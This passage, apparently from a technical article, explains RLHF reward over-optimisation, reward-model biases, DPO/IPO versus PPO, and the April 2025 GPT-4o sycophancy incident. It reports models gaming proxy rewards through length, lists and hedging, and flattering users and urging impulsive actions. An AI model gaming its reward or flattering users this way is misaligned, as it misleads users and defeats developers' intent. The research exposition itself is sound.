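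Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults probably came from the human feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model seems to have learned to score hedging highly, and the policy then hedged even when the answer was obvious.

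### How a higher score can mean a worse answer

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a very large number of comparisons, because they would have to judge the policy repeatedly as it changed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality.

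The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies using PPO without a KL penalty. The policies never received the gold score, but the researchers could calculate it at any point in training.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the gold score well:

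$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, measured in standard deviations of that score. The paper uses α and β for $a$ and $b$, but its β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Since log 1 = 0, $a$ is the gain at a distance of 1. The constant $b$ determines how quickly the benefit of moving further declines. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

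At the peak, the slope is zero:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With invented values of $a$ = 0.6 and $b$ = 0.2, the gain peaks at $d = e^2$, or about 7.4, where the KL divergence is about 55 and the gain is 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48. For the real proxies, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ was smaller for larger proxies. The last column below shows what happens if a larger proxy reduces $b$ to 0.15.

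| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold gain, $b$ = 0.2 | Gold gain, $b$ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 | 2.91 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 | 3.01 |

The two proxies are hard to tell apart at first, but the better one allows twice the gain. The policy trained on the better proxy peaks at a KL divergence of 403, where the policy trained on the weaker one has lost everything it had gained.

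Over-optimisation was also less severe with proxies trained on more comparisons, although the constants varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than guessing. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

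Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and that the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score then rises by half as much as the proxy's score, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer.

Something else must cause the gold score to fall, and Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that the policy starts writing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers even after the extra length stops helping.

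The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't detect. Its labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the cases where people prefer an answer that only looks good.

### Why the reward curve gives no warning

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the score PPO was maximising rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

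They explain this with a calculation for small changes. If a policy moves a small distance ε from its starting point, the reward usually changes in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. In the earlier example with two answers, this relationship holds fairly well even for a large change. If yes scores one point more than no, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds four times as much expected reward as raising it to 0.6, and the square root of the divergence is 4.3 times as large.

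Anthropic's straight line is consistent with OpenAI's curve, because the line describes the learned score and the curve describes the gold score. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the learned score also eventually rose in a roughly straight line. A developer who watches only the learned score would therefore see much the same steady rise before and after the gold score peaks.

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share, so it may detect over-optimisation late. Crowdworkers who compared versions of the policy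 from different points in training found improvement, but less than the scores predicted.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

### Length, lists and jargon

Length is the best-documented distortion. *A Long Way to Go* found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers in the three RLHF settings it examined. Even a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. This makes the early successes harder to interpret, because the people or models that judge the final answers may also favour length.

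Length bias can be measured by splitting a reward model's test pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), one reward model with a length penalty picked the preferred answer 79.8% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 59.0% when it was shorter.

Good answers often need to be long, so a correlation with length doesn't prove bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, for example by adding redundant phrases or turning a paragraph into a list. They asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature, then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

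The models chose the answer with more structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People liked structure too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Across all features, models and people disagreed in 39.4% of cases.

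The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns to treat such features as signs of quality will often be right on similar data, but PPO can then train the policy to produce the features without the quality.

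### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula for the optimal policy to work out when optimising a learned reward makes sycophancy more common. They showed that the rate of agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

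A small bias in the reward model can dominate the policy's behavior when β is small. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. The optimal policy then agrees 40% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1.

Even if corrections score higher on average, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can dominate once β is small enough. The effect is also weak when the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training has little agreement to amplify.

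Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They trace the problem to the comparisons, since optimisation can strengthen a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. If they are right, replacing PPO with another algorithm that approaches the same optimum would not help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

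On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

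OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, for qualities including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable answers.

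This could happen even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 1 point higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, the honest answer's combined score is 0.2 higher, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's is 0.1 higher.

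OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. It did not name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the case is evidence about the choice of reward and not about PPO in particular. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

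OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both reflected what people liked at the moment they read an answer.

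### Which remedies work?

The evidence for collecting fresh comparisons is some of the best, because people judged the resulting policies. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, using comparisons of the latest policies' answers. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and the same amount of data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The second policy's reward model learned from an even mixture of original comparisons, comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, though the experiment covered only helpfulness.

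The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that if developers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the example with $b$ = 0.2, training one new reward model halfway to the peak would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. This assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy, which may be optimistic because good answers are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of the original test comparisons, but on only 67% of those between answers from the latest policies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reported that nobody had yet systematically studied over-optimisation when the reward model is repeatedly retrained.

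More comparisons of the original kind also help, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ gave an excellent fit ($R^2$ = 0.992), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ (0.571).

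Their theory also implies a stopping rule in which the permitted KL divergence grows with $\log M$. But they tested the theory by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy. A KL limit from such a test can't simply be applied to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO both improves answers and over-optimises at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N sampling does.

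Stopping early works if developers know where the peak is. The KL penalty may be little more than another way to stop early. When Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier but did not produce a better policy at the same distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Zheng and colleagues found that a penalty was critical for long training runs, which is compatible with this result because a penalty can prevent a collapse without raising the best achievable quality. With either method, developers still have to choose the stopping point using a measure other than the reward.

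Ensembles combine several reward models. One approach, described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), uses the lowest score, and another deducts points when the models disagree. If three models score an answer 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5, the average is 0.47, but using the lowest score gives the policy a reward of −0.5, which discourages such answers. This fails when all three models make the same mistake, such as overrating long answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles hold up better if their members differ from pretraining onwards, not only in fine-tuning, but that even these share some failures. Both papers conclude that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. Ensembles also take more compute, since every member has to score every answer.

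A bounded reward limits what the policy can gain from an extreme score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes using the Bradley–Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{bounded}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Subtracting the reference answer's score centres the reward by removing the arbitrary offset that a reward model adds to each prompt's scores. The logistic function then keeps the result between 0 and 1. Raising an answer's lead from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. With β = 0.1, the bound also limits how much the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two answers to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, whereas a raw lead of 8 points would multiply them by $e^{80}$. The paper attributes the stability of its training to this bound.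 But the order of the answers stays the same, so if the reward model scores flattery above honesty, the bounded reward does too.

Correcting the reward model's preferences addresses that problem more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on RewardBench scores, but they did not train policies with the corrected models. The length correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* improved accuracy when the better answer was shorter but reduced it somewhat when the better answer was longer. In most cases the correction also led to shorter answers, which won more often in comparisons that adjust for length.

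Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest deduction from the reward for agreement that keeps sycophancy from becoming more common than in the reference model. Applying this deduction requires recognising when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release decisions and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

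## Does direct preference optimisation remove the scalar reward?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss, without a reward model, a value model or reinforcement learning. It removes the reward network but keeps the scalar reward, because the policy's probabilities imply a score for every answer. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in its subtitle.

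### From the best policy to a loss

RLHF fits a reward and then searches for the policy that maximises it, minus the KL penalty. That policy has the exact formula given earlier, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. DPO uses the formula in the other direction, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

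$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

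The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and put this difference into the reward model's loss. If $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The policy now gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model, and the other answer about 0.37 times. The margin, the quantity inside σ, is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The predicted probability that a person chooses the preferred answer is therefore σ(0.3) = 0.57, and the loss is −ln 0.57 = 0.55. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

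Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is weighted by β times the probability that the policy gives to the wrong order, which here is 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043. This makes the update smaller for pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO treats the whole answer as one action, so it doesn't estimate which tokens made an answer better. It needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model, and generates no text during training.

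### The scalar inside the policy

The implicit reward of an answer is

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, this is 0.2 for the preferred answer and −0.1 for the other. A developer can calculate it for any answer, including one outside the dataset, and rank answers by it as with an ordinary reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. It also fixes the otherwise arbitrary level of the scores. In the earlier example, yes scores one point more than no. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so their implicit rewards can only be ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which are still one point apart.

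DPO therefore has the same limits as Bradley–Terry scores. It can't represent cyclic preferences. The result about Borda counts also applies to DPO, because it holds for any scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. In the college adviser example, 80% of comparisons favoured the answer that left out the Pell Grant. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimum, like PPO's, multiplies the odds of that answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

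Some papers nevertheless call DPO "reward-free", including *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The term is accurate only in the sense that no separate network outputs the reward.

Later variants of DPO often change the scalar reward instead of removing it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys several. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), for example, has no reference model and uses β times the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward. The averaging is meant to reduce the bias towards long answers. The loss also includes a fixed target margin between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

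### What happens when everyone agrees

If every label for a pair favours the same answer, the Bradley–Terry model can predict this with certainty only if the difference in scores is infinite. DPO's loss on the pair therefore keeps falling as the difference grows, and its minimum is a policy that never gives the losing answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is true whatever the value of β, the coefficient that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model. A larger β means that a smaller change in probabilities produces a given difference in scores, but it doesn't change the policy that minimises the loss.

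Such pairs are common. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and three people picked at random label the pair, all three will choose that answer 51% of the time. If only one person labels each pair, as in most preference datasets, every pair that appears once is unanimous.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in theory, but in practice developers keep its scores from growing very large. If the preferred response's lead stops at 4 points, β still matters, because the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{4/\beta}$, or about 55 when β = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model's imperfect fit to the labels keeps the final policy close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Developers can still stop DPO training early.

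### How IPO changes the target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the objective. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, maximising the score is the same as maximising the average log-odds of beating another answer. On that scale, raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about one point, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate itself, still with a KL penalty, so the first improvement adds 0.23 and the second 0.006.

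With $h_\theta$ again as the log-ratio, IPO's loss on one pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

IPO uses the same margin as DPO but gives it a target of 0.5. In the worked example, the margin of 0.3 is too small, so IPO increases it. If the margin reached 0.7, IPO would reduce it, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. If 80% of labels favour one answer and 20% the other, the targets of +0.5 and −0.5 average to a margin of 0.3. DPO's optimal margin for the same labels is ln 4, or 1.39.

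The table shows the probability of the winning answer at the optimum when there are only two answers, everyone prefers the same one, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5.

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

With IPO, β again controls how far the policy moves, although a small β still gives an almost certain answer.

Small simulations with three possible answers confirmed this difference. DPO moved an answer's probability to 1 at every strength of regularisation tested if the answer won all its comparisons, and to 0 if it never won. The second case is more worrying for language models, because most possible answers appear rarely or never in a dataset, and an answer that appears only once, paired with an equally preferred answer, has a 50% chance of losing. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when the regularisation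 was strong. The simulations involved no language models, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

IPO still relies on a scalar, although *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as free of a preference model because it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF could reach the same optimum if the reward were an answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. This reward is one number per answer, and for three answers in an even cycle it is 50% each.

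### When DPO and PPO should agree

In theory, DPO and RLHF with PPO have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed this for preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that it also holds for preferences that don't fit the model, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite, which rules out unanimous pairs. The result also depends on three conditions that real training does not meet exactly: the networks can represent any policy and any reward, the data covers all the relevant answers, and both methods reach their optimum.

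DPO's loss depends only on answers in its fixed dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the labels compare only the first two. If 73% of people prefer the first answer to the second and β is 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21% satisfy this, but so do 7%, 3% and 90%. The loss is therefore the same for a sensible policy and for one that nearly always gives an answer nobody has judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO has the same weakness if the data leaves out answers that the reference model can give.

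A reward model's score for the third answer is also a guess, but that score and the KL penalty together determine a single best policy. PPO also samples the third answer, so the penalty applies to it directly. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem of eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was missing from the data. The reward model overrated some missing answers too, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect.

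They also prove that, under ideal conditions, every policy RLHF with PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise DPO's loss. Their proof of the second part uses a reference model that gives one answer a probability of exactly zero. Language models give every answer some probability, so for them the practical difference is a matter of degree.

Coverage measures how well the dataset represents the answers a policy might give. If a policy gives an answer 10% of the time but that answer makes up only one in a million training samples, the ratio of the two frequencies is 100,000, and the data provide very little information about the policy. According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need this ratio to be bounded for every possible policy to find the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs it to be bounded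 only for the best policy. This helps explain why PPO might do better when preference data lack variety. But sampling new answers adds no new human judgements, so PPO gains only if the reward model scores those answers accurately.

A real policy network has limited capacity, so it can't match the ideal policy everywhere. DPO minimises the effect of the resulting errors on the dataset's pairs, whereas PPO minimises their effect on the policy's own answers. The two methods can therefore produce different policies even with perfect labels.

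**Falling probability of preferred answers.** DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios, not their level. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same margin of 0.3, and the same loss of 0.55, as +2 and −1. But with the first pair, the policy gives the preferred answer less than 2% of its original probability. The probability can fall this way because all answers depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes the losing answer less likely can also make a similar preferred answer less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both. Raheja and Pochhi call this likelihood displacement and attribute it to the limits of offline data.

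*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit in its use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. They describe a hybrid method, HyPO, that uses the fixed pairs for DPO's loss but measures the KL divergence on fresh answers from the policy. This limits drift towards answers outside the dataset without new labels or a reward model.

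### Comparisons on a single objective

DPO did better than PPO in the first comparison. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

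Whether DPO's summaries beat PPO's depended on the judge and the instructions. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, but 54% when the instructions also mentioned conciseness. The PPO baselines may also have been weak. For dialogue, the researchers tried a public PPO model and couldn't find a setting at which it beat the base model.

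Xu and colleagues studied that second problem and found that PPO needs careful tuning. On introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning, but only 18.0% after a basic PPO setup. Rescaling the advantages, the step that Qi and colleagues later criticised, raised this to 38.1%. Larger batches and a slowly updated reference model brought it to 44.4%. The same changes made little difference on dialogue.

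The comparison used this tuned version of PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The score in the table comes from a reward model that none of the methods used in training. Iterative DPO is a version of DPO that trains the model on its own answers.

| Method | Independent reward score | GPT-4 prefers it to SFT | GPT-4 prefers SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
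| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

When GPT-4 compared PPO and DPO directly, it preferred PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, and called the rest ties.

The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. The reward came from running test cases, so this result concerns training on fixed pairs and doesn't measure how well PPO uses a learned score.

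Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. The table gives average scores across six categories of skill, measured on 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
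|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Choosing the best dataset instead of the worst raised the score by 6.3 points with either method. Labelling UltraFeedback with the average of ratings for separate qualities, instead of one overall rating, also improved DPO by 0.7 points.

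The differences between PPO and DPO on individual skills varied a lot by dataset. PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Its average advantage in safety, 2.3 points, came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. PPO was 2.5 points worse on average in truthfulness, mostly because it scored 8 points lower on Nectar.

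A separate reward model also gives developers more to adjust. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on school mathematics problems from 53 to 58, although the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge because the policy also serves as the reward model.

Across these results, well-tuned PPO does slightly better than offline DPO in general and much better on difficult code. The results come from models released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about which method would work better on a current model. They also don't show whether PPO's advantage comes from its loss function or from training on newly generated answers.

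### Is it the loss or the fresh answers?

DPO can train on newly generated answers instead of a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. Iterative DPO generates a large set of these pairs before each round of training. If the judge is a reward model, training again uses an explicit scalar reward, but the usual labels keep only the order of the scores. A pair scored 4.8 and 4.7 gets the same label as a pair scored 4.8 and −3, whereas PPO would also use the size of the gap.

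Iterative DPO keeps DPO's loss but trains on freshly generated answers. In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, switching from DPO to iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap to PPO (0.067 of 0.107 points). On that measure, fresh answers account for more of PPO's advantage than its loss does.

The split is only a rough estimate, for three reasons. Iterative DPO also replaced human labels with those of a reward model, so the 0.067 points combine the effects of both changes. It generated new answers only once per round, while PPO did so at every iteration, so stale answers may account for part of the remaining 0.040 points. And there was hardly any difference in GPT-4's comparisons, where iterative DPO beat the SFT model in 54% of cases and ordinary DPO beat it in 53%.

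Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a mismatch between the data and the policy can matter. Xu and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and trained it with DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which answers are safe. After training, 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF before applying DPO, the figure rose to 71.8%. Both runs used the same DPO loss, although the extra fine-tuning may also have made the model safer directly.

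DPO did poorly on code even when it was trained on newly sampled answers. On APPS, iterative DPO with the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of introductory problems, fewer than the 38.6% before training, while PPO reached 44.4%. Test cases labelled the answers almost perfectly, so labelling errors can't explain this. One difference is that some pairs included a program the policy didn't write. The base model often failed to produce a correct program for a prompt, and the researchers then used a solution from the dataset as the winner.

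*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with online DPO, giving both a trained reward model. Online DPO could reach a higher reward, but it moved further from the reference model for each point of reward gained. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, and neither method is clearly better. The extra reward may not mean better answers, because of over-optimisation.

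### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its policy can still over-optimise. The theorem by Xu and colleagues implies that any policy with which PPO exploits a faulty reward model also minimises DPO's loss, so DPO can arrive at it too. If labellers favoured long answers, for example, both methods can learn to score longer answers higher.

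In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in their dialogue model's win rate late in training and wondered whether over-optimisation was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which fitted the formula from Gao and colleagues to methods such as DPO, makes that explanation plausible.

DPO's training loss, like PPO's reward, can improve even when the policy's answers don't. With β = 0.1, increasing the gap between the log-ratios from 10 to 40 raises the margin from 1 to 4 and cuts the loss on a pair from 0.31 to 0.02, although the label hasn't changed and the policy already ranked the pair correctly. The lower loss shows only that the policy has become more extreme, so developers have to generate and judge new answers to find out whether it has improved.

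## Can reinforcement learning use comparisons instead of absolute scores?

Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. PPO trains on the scores themselves and relies on the value model to remove their arbitrary offset. Several newer algorithms instead compare each answer with others to the same prompt, but most still use a reward model that gives each answer one number. To represent a cycle of preferences, training needs a model that judges pairs and an opponent that changes as the policy changes.

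### Why PPO reacts to a shift in the scores

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a prompt 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 6.2 and 5.2. The first answer scores one point higher in both cases, so the two models represent the same preferences. Wu and colleagues call two reward models equivalent if their scores differ only by a constant for each prompt. They call an algorithm invariant if it makes the same update with either of two equivalent reward models on the same batch of answers. They proved that PPO is not invariant when the value model starts from the same parameters in both cases.

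We can see why by leaving out the KL penalty, treating each answer as one action, and supposing that the value model predicts a reward of 0.7 for this prompt.

| Reward model | Advantage of the better answer | Advantage of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

With the higher scores, PPO raises the probability of both answers, and it does so almost as strongly for the worse one as for the better one. Once the value model has learned to predict 5.7, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 again, so the shift in scores does harm only until then.

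If λ is 1, this harm is mostly noise, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the average gradient. If λ is 0.95, a positive shift also systematically favours tokens that end the answer sooner, because it raises the last token's advantage by the full 5 points but that of a token 50 places earlier by only 0.4.

Some common practices reduce the problem. If developers copy the value model from the reward model, the copy already includes any shift that is the same for every prompt. Subtracting the batch's average advantage also removes a common shift, but not one that differs between prompts. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, with answers scored 1.2 and 0.2 for the first and 6.2 and 5.2 for the second, and the value model predicts 0.7 for both prompts. After subtracting the average, the advantages are −2 and −3 for the first prompt's answers and 3 and 2 for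 the second's. PPO then discourages both answers to the first prompt and encourages both answers to the second.

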